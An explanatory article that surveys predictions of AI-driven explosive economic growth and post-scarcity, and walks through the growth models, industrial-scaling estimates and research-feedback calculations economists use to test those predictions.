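# Will AI Make the Economy Double Every Few Years? Predictions of Post-Scarcity and How Economists Test Them

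## What is being predicted, and how to read a growth rate

Economic growth is the yearly rise in what an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half, which doubles it roughly every 35 years. Some leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies and some researchers now expect AI to raise growth to 10%, 30% or even 100% a year. Output would then double every few years, or every year. A few of them also expect scarcity to end, with ordinary goods and services costing next to nothing. Most economists who have estimated AI's effect on growth expect it to add much less, often a fraction of one percentage point a year.

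### The high predictions

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described growth of 20% a year in the developing world as a "dream scenario" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Half would come from AI-assisted economic policy and half from the spread of AI-accelerated technology. He cited East Asia as a precedent, where several economies grew by about 10% a year late in the twentieth century. Those countries were catching up with richer ones, so they are a weaker guide to what the United States could do. By early 2026 he was applying similar numbers to the economy as a whole. "I think we may get 10-20% per year growth in the economy," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, while ruling out 300%. According to *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, by the newsletter writer Saanya Ojha, he suggested the same range as a sustained rate in his January 2026 essay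 *The Adolescence of Technology*. In February he gave The New York Times a narrower range, 10-15%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went higher, writing in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised readers of a widely shared 2026 post to start "pricing in economic doublings" when they think about the 2030s. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, read this as growth of 100% a year. Douglas's phrase could also describe slower growth, since two doublings within the decade would take about 15% a year and three about 23%.

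Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, endorsed Douglas's post. He has also spoken of double-digit and triple-digit growth, and of a "universal high income" for everyone. On 9 September 2026 he posted that AI and robots "will more than double the global economy in less than 10 years" (Phillips, 2026, *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy*). That requires growth of at least a little over 7% a year, about a quarter of Aschenbrenner's rate.

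Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October 2026 that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now. He was speaking at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic联合创始人*. His forecast implies growth of roughly 10% a year over four years, or less if the $44 trillion includes inflation. Clark made the figure conditional on continued technical progress and granted that it sounded exaggerated. Anthropic was then preparing to sell its shares to the public. Moll and Imas point out that in Anthropic's own economic scenarios, growth reaches double digits only in the one labelled "extreme".

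### The low and middle forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth. The additions are in percentage points, so adding 1.5 points to 2% growth makes 3.5%.

| Forecaster | Addition to yearly growth (points) | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, Nobel laureate (2024) | 0.07 | AI cuts costs in 4.6% of US tasks within ten years |
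| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 0.15 | AI affects roughly 10% of US output at first; no new products |
| IMF economists (2025) | 0.2 | Acemoglu's method, applied to Europe over five years |
| OECD, the rich countries' research body (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 | AI saves 30% of costs on the tasks it helps with |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) | 0.68 to 1.3 | The top of the range matches electricity's effect in 1920s Europe |
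| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work; no robots |
| Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek (2023) | 2.8 | Office and other mental work becomes 30% more productive, and innovation speeds up |
| Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) | 18 | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE, a simulation by the research group Epoch AI (2025) | 30 | Investors pour trillions into computing; AI automates most tasks within two decades |

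The forecasts measure different things. Acemoglu and the OECD count gains in technology alone, Goldman Sachs counts output per worker, and the figures of 18 and 30 are total growth rates, which include growth that would have happened without AI. Even after allowing for that, the range is enormous. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, calculates that by 2035 the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts comes to nearly a quadrillion dollars, more than the world now produces in a decade.

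Most of the difference between the forecasts comes from one assumption, the share of work that AI takes over. Acemoglu assumes that AI affects less than 5% of tasks, while Korinek and Suh assume it affects all of them. The low forecasts date from 2023 to 2025 and rely largely on evidence about what the chatbots of those years could do, so a reader who expects much more capable systems has reason to give them less weight. The high forecasts also deserve less weight, since Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. He expects such growth later and doubts that any one model is right.

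Moll and Imas take a middle position. They are "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4-5% a more reasonable baseline, which would be more than twice the usual rate.

### What the figures count

In forecasts that output will double, "output" nearly always means gross domestic product (GDP), the value added by all production in a country in a year, or gross world product (GWP), the sum of GDP over all countries. A firm's value added is its sales minus the cost of the inputs it buys from other firms. Suppose a farmer sells wheat for $1 to a miller, who sells flour for $2 to a baker, who sells bread for $5. GDP rises by $5, while gross output, the total of all sales, rises by $8 because it counts the wheat three times and the flour twice.

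Amodei told Patel that he finds it hard to imagine the AI industry not earning trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. That revenue would not add the same amount to GDP. When a software firm pays for an AI model and builds the cost into its own prices, both firms' sales include the fee, and some of the money spent on AI would otherwise have gone to other products.

"Real" GDP is GDP corrected for price changes, and forecasts of fast growth should be read as forecasts of real growth. The correction would be especially important in a world like the one Musk expects, where prices fall, because the dollar value of output could shrink while the quantity of goods soared. Real GDP is still not a simple count of goods, since statisticians calculate its growth by averaging the growth of different goods, weighted by each one's share of spending. If goods that take 5% of spending doubled in quantity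 in one year while everything else grew by 2%, real GDP would rise by about 7%. "Real GDP is not a quantity," the Stanford economist Phil Trammell said on an Epoch AI podcast. New goods are even harder to account for because they have no earlier price to compare with. So an economy could change a great deal in ways the statistics record badly, and Moll and Imas accept that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI.

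Total growth also differs from growth per person. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines GWP as the number of people in the world multiplied by their average income. GWP can double because the population doubles, even if average income stays the same. The difference hardly matters at the growth rates in the high predictions. If population grew by 1% a year and GWP by 30%, income per person would grow by almost 29%.

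### Doubling times, and why levels are easier to judge

An economy that grows at a steady annual rate *g* is (1 + *g*)ᵀ times as large after *T* years. Setting this factor equal to 2 and solving for *T* gives the doubling time, ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is a decimal (0.10 for 10%).

| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
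|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5 | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,600 times |
| 100% | 1 | 33,000 times | 1.1 billion times |

People are bad at sensing the difference between these rates, so Moll and Imas advise first estimating how much richer the country will be in 15 years and then converting that estimate to a yearly rate. Doubling in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, while a tenfold increase takes 16.6%. American GDP per person is now around $90,000, so it would reach about $180,000 in the first case and $900,000 in the second.

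The conversion assumes steady growth from the first year, which nobody expects. If growth stayed at 2% for five years before AI raised it, a tenfold rise within 15 years would require growth of nearly 25% a year for the remaining ten.

In news reports, a rise in the level of GDP is easy to confuse with a growth rate. Goldman Sachs wrote in 2023 that AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7% a year. The investment firm ARK Invest has also used the figure 7% (Harford, 2025, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*), but it meant 7% every year, which nearly doubles an economy in ten years.

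Economists call a one-time rise in output a level effect and a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate a growth effect. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek combined the two. They estimated that mental work makes up about 60% of the economy, so if AI made it 30% more productive, output would rise by a one-time 18%. They then added one percentage point to yearly growth to account for faster innovation. Over 20 years, output would nearly double, compared with a rise of about a third without AI. By the end, the extra yearly growth would contribute more than the one-time 18% rise because it compounds.

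Thinking in levels is a good check on a careless forecast, but a startling level does not refute one, because ordinary growth also produces startling levels if it lasts long enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who observes that another century of world growth at its usual 3.5% would make the economy about 30 times bigger, and that this could not happen by simply producing more of what people produce now. At 30% a year, the economy would grow that much in 13 years.

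### Explosive growth and post-scarcity

Researchers call growth at the top of the range "explosive." Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), count growth as explosive when real GWP in some year, as statistical agencies measure it, exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Davidson had used a simpler threshold of more than 30% growth in a year. The later definition excludes recoveries from a slump. If a war or pandemic cut world output by a quarter and it recovered fully the next year, output would grow 33% that year but only return to its old peak.

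The date in a forecast matters as much as the rate. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same work, puts the odds of explosive growth by the end of this century at about even, perhaps slightly better. That is compatible with the view of Moll and Imas, who think double-digit growth is very unlikely before about 2040 and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Amodei and Aschenbrenner, whose forecasts cover the next decade or so, do disagree with Moll and Imas.

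Predicting post-scarcity goes further than predicting any growth rate. In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that by 2036 AI and robots would supply more goods and services than anyone could consume, so money "won't matter" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). This assumes that human wants are limited and that the goods reach everyone. The investor Vinod Khosla questioned the second assumption, saying that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Fast growth alone guarantees neither. Even if the world economy doubled by 2036, the average person on Earth would still be far poorer than the average American is today.

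### Where growth comes from

To judge whether such rates are possible, economists start from a production function, which relates an economy's output to its inputs. The basic version has two inputs, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour, and a technology term that sets how much output given amounts of them yield. Economists measure technology as total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of capital and labour.

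Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, since a second factory with a second workforce makes as much as the first. Doubling capital alone raises output by less. A baker with two ovens bakes more than with one, but a tenth oven would mostly stand idle. Economists call this diminishing returns, and the division of national income gives a rough idea of how strong the effect is. In the United States, workers receive about 60% and the owners of capital about 40%, so 10% more capital raises output by about 4%, and 10% more labour raises it by about 6%.

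This puts a tight limit on growth. Capital is a product, so over long periods it grows about as fast as output. If both grow at rate *g* and the workforce stays the same size, then *g* = 0.4*g* + TFP growth, so *g* equals TFP growth divided by 0.6. Technology that improves by 1.2% a year gives growth of 2%. Growth of 10% would need technology to improve by 6% a year, and growth of 30% would need 18%. The same division explains why the OECD's figure of 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP becomes 0.4 to 0.9 points for output per worker, because better technology also leads firms to install more capital.

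The limit comes from labour, because firms can build more machines when output grows but cannot manufacture more workers. Epoch AI's researchers argue that if AI systems could do people's jobs, firms could buy "digital workers" just as they buy machines, and all the inputs could grow with output. In the calculation above, the share that depends on human labour would then fall from 0.6 towards zero, and a given improvement in technology would produce faster and faster growth.

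## Growth when machines replace labour

The standard account of why labour limits growth comes from the economist Robert Solow's 1956 model. Each year a country saves a share *s* of its output and turns it into new machines and buildings, while a share *d* of its capital wears out. Suppose a country produces 100 a year and has capital of 300, roughly the American ratio. If it saves 25% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, it invests 25 and needs 15 of that for replacements. Its capital therefore grows by 10, or a little over 3%.

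With a fixed workforce and unchanging technology, diminishing returns make this growth fade. A 3% rise in capital raises output by only a little over 1%, so capital grows faster than output, and replacing worn-out capital takes a larger share of each year's saving. Once capital equals five years of output, replacement takes all of the 25% of output that is saved, and growth stops. By then output has risen by about 40%, and only better technology can raise it further.

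If machines could do every job, including building and repairing machines, doubling the machines would also double the workforce. Output would then double too, and diminishing returns would disappear. Economists write this as *Y* = *AK*, where *Y* is output, *K* is capital and *A* is the output a dollar of capital produces in a year. Such an economy grows at the rate *sA* − *d*, where *s* is the share of output invested and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. It keeps growing at that rate even if nobody invents anything.

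The rate need not be high. When capital is worth three years of output, each dollar of it yields about 33 cents a year, and 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05 gives growth of about 3%. For growth of 30%, each dollar must yield (0.30 + 0.05) / 0.25, or $1.40 a year. Doubling every year takes a yield of about $3 if new machines start building further machines as soon as they are ready. If owners reinvested only once a year, doubling would take $4.20. (Continuous reinvestment also lowers the figure for 30% growth, to about $1.25.)

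A higher saving rate would also help. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects the rate to rise a great deal. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce partly because extra factories would have no workers. If machines staffed the factories, that reason would disappear. But even if the country saved everything, today's yield of 33 cents would give growth of only 28%, so forecasts of yearly doubling need a much higher yield.

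### Why automation itself raises the yield

An extra dollar of capital today adds only about 13 cents a year to output, far less than the average dollar of capital does, because few people are free to run new machines. A robot adds labour as well as capital. In Binder's example, a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and works nearly around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. It does about $260,000 worth of work in a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

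Yields of that size would not last. As robots multiplied, their labour would become cheaper, and each would still need tools, buildings and electricity. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025), a survey of growth models, includes one in which this happens. Owners can turn each dollar of capital into either ordinary equipment or robots that do people's work, and they divide it so that the last dollar earns the same either way. If equipment earns 40% of income and human and robot labour together earn 60%, owners end up putting 40 cents of every dollar into equipment and 60 cents into robots.

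The yield of capital then depends on the cost of a machine that can do one worker's job. American output per worker is roughly $190,000 a year. With that figure, and saving and wear as before, the model gives these results:

| Cost of a machine that does one worker's job | Yearly yield per dollar of capital | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $190,000 (one year's output per worker) | $0.33 | 21 years |
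| $19,000 (a tenth) | $1.31 | 2.5 years |
| $4,750 (a fortieth) | $3.00 | 1 year |

Binder's robot works as many hours as four people, so it costs about $10,000 per worker replaced, including computing. That cost falls between the last two rows. The calculation is optimistic about robots because it assumes they do every job as well as people and wear out no faster than the average machine or building.

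In the same model, firms would already profit from building a robot that cost less than about $850,000, if it could do a worker's whole job and lasted as long as other capital. They don't do so mainly because no such robot exists. Trammell and Korinek add that such machines would eventually be profitable even if their price never fell, because wages keep rising.

They describe *A* in a fully automated economy as "how many machines a machine can build per year". Better software does not remove this limit. Copying an AI system costs almost nothing, but every copy needs a chip to run on, and physical work needs a machine to do it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, conclude that after full automation the slowest-growing essential input would be physical capital such as chips and robots. The forecasts therefore depend on how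 long an economy's equipment takes to reproduce itself.

### How fast industry could copy itself

The most detailed estimate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that Binder published in 2026. He used US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment and buildings each one owns. From these he calculated the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

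Suppose an economy has one industry, in which a dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and requires *k* dollars of capital, a fraction *d* of which wears out each year. After paying for materials and replacing worn-out capital, the industry has 1 − *a* − *dk* left over per dollar of output. Each extra dollar of capacity costs *k*, so the industry can grow at (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d* a year, which is the *AK* formula with a saving rate of 100%. Binder did the same calculation for all industries together and let their proportions shift towards the fastest-growing mix. In that mix, machinery's share of output is sixteen times what it is now and basic metals' share is eleven times, while consumer goods drop out.

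His doubling times, in years, lengthen as he adds realistic costs one after another:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Machines run as much as now | Factories staffed around the clock | Machines never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and owners reinvest everything | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| $30,000 robots and rented computing replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining needs twice the equipment, and costlier power replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
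| Buildings take six months to come into use, equipment one month | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Consumption slows growth more than any physical cost in the table. The figures also depend on a guess about how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. Binder tested a case in which robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times the computing. The economy then doubles in 2.1 years at present running hours with everything reinvested, compared with 1.2 years in his central case.

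Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because an economy full of self-reproducing machines would radically change the prices that GDP depends on. Physical output could therefore double without real GDP doubling.

He notes that his result agrees with earlier estimates that assume full automation, including one in Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's 2025 piece on an "industrial explosion" for the research group Forethought.

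In the fourth part of the series, Binder estimates how long individual industries would need to replace their own capital, counting everything their suppliers use. He assumes that robots staff the factories around the clock and that firms drop offices and other facilities for people. Computing would need about 10 days, steel 18 days, and machine-tool makers and power plants about a month each. The whole economy would still need about seven months to double, since all industries would have to expand at once and build the equipment they need from each other.

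Energy limits growth the most. If solar panels replaced fossil fuels, the power industry would need 1.6 years to replace itself, and the whole economy would double in about 1.4 years. Binder also sketches a much lighter solar grid, built to last one year, that could in principle double within weeks. It would need solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. He also accepts that vehicles, robots and chips might expand more slowly than the grid.

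Changing production methods could speed up growth without any new technology. In the third part, Binder estimates doubling times of four to eight months if firms redesigned production around cheap machine labour. They could build equipment that costs less but wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. They could also return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers and less machinery per ton than a modern one. That is an advantage when workers are cheap to build. This estimate is less certain than the one-year figure because it extrapolates from evidence about small changes in wages to a collapse in the cost of labour.

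Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, looks only at robots in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). He starts from a price of about $100,000 for a humanoid and production of perhaps 10,000 a year. He expects the price to fall by about 20% each time production doubles, as happened with solar panels, so ten doublings would cut it to about a tenth. He thinks makers could reach a billion robots a year within five years of the robots becoming capable enough, mainly by converting car factories.

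*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, examines factory construction and the supply of components. By Binder's account, Epoch AI considers 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030 if demand surges, which is around 1% of Todd's figure. The two estimates count from different starting points, but Todd also allows less for delay. He compares the weight of material in robots with the weight that car makers already handle, which is a poor guide to the supply of scarce parts such as precision gears.

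### The first doubling would take longest

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy makes too few machine tools and too little metal for that mix, and changing it would take time. In the second part of the series, Binder models the change while requiring that nobody's consumption falls below today's level. He measures the economy's size by the output of power and other utilities, since every industry needs energy. With plausible saving rates and construction delays, that output doubles four to five years after full automation and doubles again about two years later.

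The size of the initial investment has a surprisingly small effect on how soon the economy doubles. In a simplified version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors divert 13% of GDP into a self-reproducing robot industry, and in about twelve if they divert only 0.1%. Repurposing existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because most of them are homes, shops and other things people still use.

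In the model, a planner directs investment towards the fastest path, so the result is close to the best possible speed. Mistakes, permits and disputes over land would slow real investors. But competition between countries might push saving far above today's rate.

Chips are the most disputed step. Readers of the first post objected that the most advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that extra money might not expand them quickly enough. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even at pessimistic prices. He conceded that his data might hide the problem, because chip making is counted as part of a larger industry. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* questions how much the output of advanced chip factories would speed up over a decade if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed. That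 is a weaker assumption than Binder's, because it leaves out robots that can build and run the factories.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder from Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, made a more general objection. He thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. His own calculation assumes capable robots, so it offers no evidence on when they will arrive.

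So far there is little sign of a self-reproducing industry. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* measures the share of spending on a product that goes to the owners of capital, rather than to workers, across its whole supply chain. If machines made the product and everything that went into it, the share would be 100%. In July 2026 the share for electronics was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century.

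### Lasting growth and temporary surges

AI could also produce very fast growth for a while without changing the long-run rate. Trammell and Korinek show this with a model in which production requires many tasks. Suppose AI automates half of the tasks that people still do. The workers move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much labour. Output then doubles even if no task can replace another. If tasks can partly replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (values below 1 mean that replacement is hard), output rises to as much as four times its original level once firms have installed enough machines.

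If this took ten years, it could add up to 15 percentage points to annual growth. Growth would then return to its old rate, but output would be permanently higher. Only a steady stream of such changes, or the automation of practically everything, would keep growth high. *Explosive growth from AI automation* therefore treats the surge from rapid automation and the growing AI workforce as separate causes of explosive growth. A surge alone could count as explosive growth, since a single year above the threshold is enough.

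The economy may switch to lasting growth before AI can do every task. Korinek and Suh found that this happens when automation runs far ahead of investment. There are then too few machines to do all the tasks they could do, so people and machines work on the same tasks. An extra machine adds to output in the same way as an extra worker, so labour stops limiting growth for as long as automation stays ahead. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 18% a year.

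Some work may always need people, and the effect on growth depends on which industries that work is in. Binder argues that AI's ability to replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is irrelevant to how fast machines can multiply. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar result for machines, but find that consumption grows more slowly. In their example, machines make more machines without human labour, but consumer goods still need people, and capital earns 40% of the income from producing those goods. If the stock of machines grew by 70% a year, consumption would grow by about 28%. That result requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between capital and labour in consumer industries. If the elasticity is lower, as most estimates for the present economy suggest, the need for human labour would limit consumption however many machines there were.

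In most of these models, labour's share of income falls towards zero, but total income grows so fast that wages can still rise. Wages rise rapidly if machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, because workers gain from the abundance of machines. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate, and can even fall when owners find robots so profitable that they stop buying the equipment that makes human workers productive.

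Steady technical progress would make growth in an automated economy accelerate. If the number of machines that each machine could build rose every year, Trammell and Korinek write, the stock of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. A resource in fixed supply, such as land, would prevent this acceleration, but growth could still be very fast. They put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%. Today, technical progress of 1.2% a year divided by labour's 60% share of income gives growth of 2%. If machines replaced labour, the divisor would be the resource share instead, and at 5% the same progress would give growth of 24%. If resources became scarcer and their share rose to 20%, growth would be 6%.

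## Growth when AI does the research

These calculations take the pace of technical progress as given, but progress comes from research, which AI might also take over. Research differs from ordinary production because many people can use its results at once. Unlike an oven, a recipe can be used by every baker in the world at the same time, so one researcher who finds a better recipe can raise output in every bakery. More research can therefore make a country richer per person as well as in total.

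### Why growth needs more and more researchers

The standard equation for new ideas comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. In the form that Trammell and Korinek use, technology improves each year at the rate

*g* = *c* × *L*^λ / *A*^β

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. The parameter λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If it equals 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it equals 0.5, they are only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them discover the same things. The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If it equals 1, then once technology has doubled, the same researchers can improve it only half as fast.

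A fixed number of researchers therefore produces slower and slower growth. Growth stays steady only if *L*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β, which means technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. If λ/β is one third and the number of researchers rises by 3% a year, technology improves by 1% a year.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated λ/β at roughly one third in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). At that value, research effort must double three times, an eightfold rise, for technology to double once. They also found that keeping up the usual pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Part of this decline in research productivity may come from the profession taking in less able people as it expanded. After allowing for this, the economists Ekerdt and Wu put λ/β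 at about three fifths.

### When AI systems are the researchers

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which then improve the software further. This loop speeds up only if the extra researchers more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

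Under the simplifying assumption that no effort is duplicated (λ = 1), the equation implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much work as the one before. The workforce is also twice as large, so each doubling takes 2^β / 2 times as long. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Doublings of efficiency each time total research doubles | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for successive doublings (months) |
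|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

When β is 0.5, each doubling comes so much faster than the last that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. When β is 2, four doublings take 15 years. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of technology. When researchers duplicate some of each other's work, this means that λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, must be greater than 1.

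A similar loop could run through the whole economy, since better technology raises output and higher output pays for more machines to do research. Returns of one third are far too low to sustain it. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone would not keep growth going with a constant population. If the population grew by 1% a year, it would raise long-run technology growth only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

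Growth could still be very fast for a while. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world now has. The capacity of those chips had been doubling about every ten months. Suppose research effort in every field eventually rose a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. Even with returns of one third, technology would improve about tenfold. If that took 30 years, growth would be about 8% a year, and it would slow again once research effort stopped rising.

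### When the models give infinite output

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. This happens in their model if machines make all goods while technology keeps improving. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a particular date, which can happen if machines do all the research.

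In this model, technology becomes infinite in a finite time because its growth rate rises with its level, *A*. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to *A*^0.5 and starts at 10% a year. Each doubling then takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 1 / (0.5 × 0.10) = 20 years.

This result depends on Aghion and colleagues' assumption that a given amount of research adds more to technology when technology is already advanced. In the equation above, with λ = 1, that means a β below 1. If β is 3, as the estimate by Bloom and his co-authors implies, there would be no explosion even if AI did every research task.

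Partial automation of research usually does not make growth explode either. When research tasks cannot easily replace one another, human researchers limit progress as long as some tasks need them. A one-time rise in automation then raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If AI took over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth would be permanently higher because people would concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, but it would not explode.

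Growth can explode without full automation if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. Under Trammell and Korinek's condition for this case, machines that did half the work of production would also need to do more than a quarter of the research if β were 0.5. If β were 3, even doing all the research would not be enough.

Infinite output is impossible, so the models must fail at some point. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that frictions usually slow this kind of growth long before it reaches infinity, flattening the curve into an S-shape. They add that nobody knows when that would happen to AI research. The models are more useful for judging whether growth would speed up than for predicting where it would end.

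### Whether AI research is above the threshold

Returns to research differ greatly between fields, according to estimates from Trammell and Korinek and from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI.

| Field | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.33 | |
| Whole economy, allowing for researchers' falling average ability | 0.6 | |
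| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI efficiency at fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 or 1.26 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer chips | 5 | |

The figure for chips is probably too high because it counts any progress that came from other fields as the work of the industry's own researchers. The software estimates fall on both sides of 1, and most of their ranges include 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even on the same chips.

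Tadepalli argues that a single ratio hides two separate requirements. AI must become more efficient, so that the same chips can do more research, and more capable, so that it can do a larger share of research tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and the total supply of AI research work does not grow.

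On recent trends, AI's efficiency at fixed tasks improves about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. Doubling research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the minimum of 2 times needed for acceleration. The capability estimate uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The returns for capability are therefore 3.45, well above the separate threshold for capability.

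When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from the range of published evidence, AI progress accelerated by itself in 49% of cases. That share depends on which ranges a researcher chooses, so it is not the probability that this will happen. Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. AI progress accelerated by itself in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, and the most relevant one relies on a small set of open models over a short period.

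Another way to measure the loop is by how much each improvement in AI speeds up research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measuring AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate roughly that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

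Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9% per point. To reach the 15% threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining. But they think it is getting stronger, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

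In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Even if that happened, progress might not accelerate, because returns to research could still be below 1.

### Loops that reinforce each other

AI could speed up its own progress through three feedback loops: improving AI software, designing better chips and, with robots, building more chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. Production has an advantage because a second factory can copy the first, whereas researchers have to find something new each time.

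Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain themselves may be self-sustaining when combined. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software leads to a further improvement of 0.7%. Each round is then smaller than the last, and the process fades. If revenue from the better software also buys chips that add another 0.4%, the total is 1.1% and each round is larger than the last.

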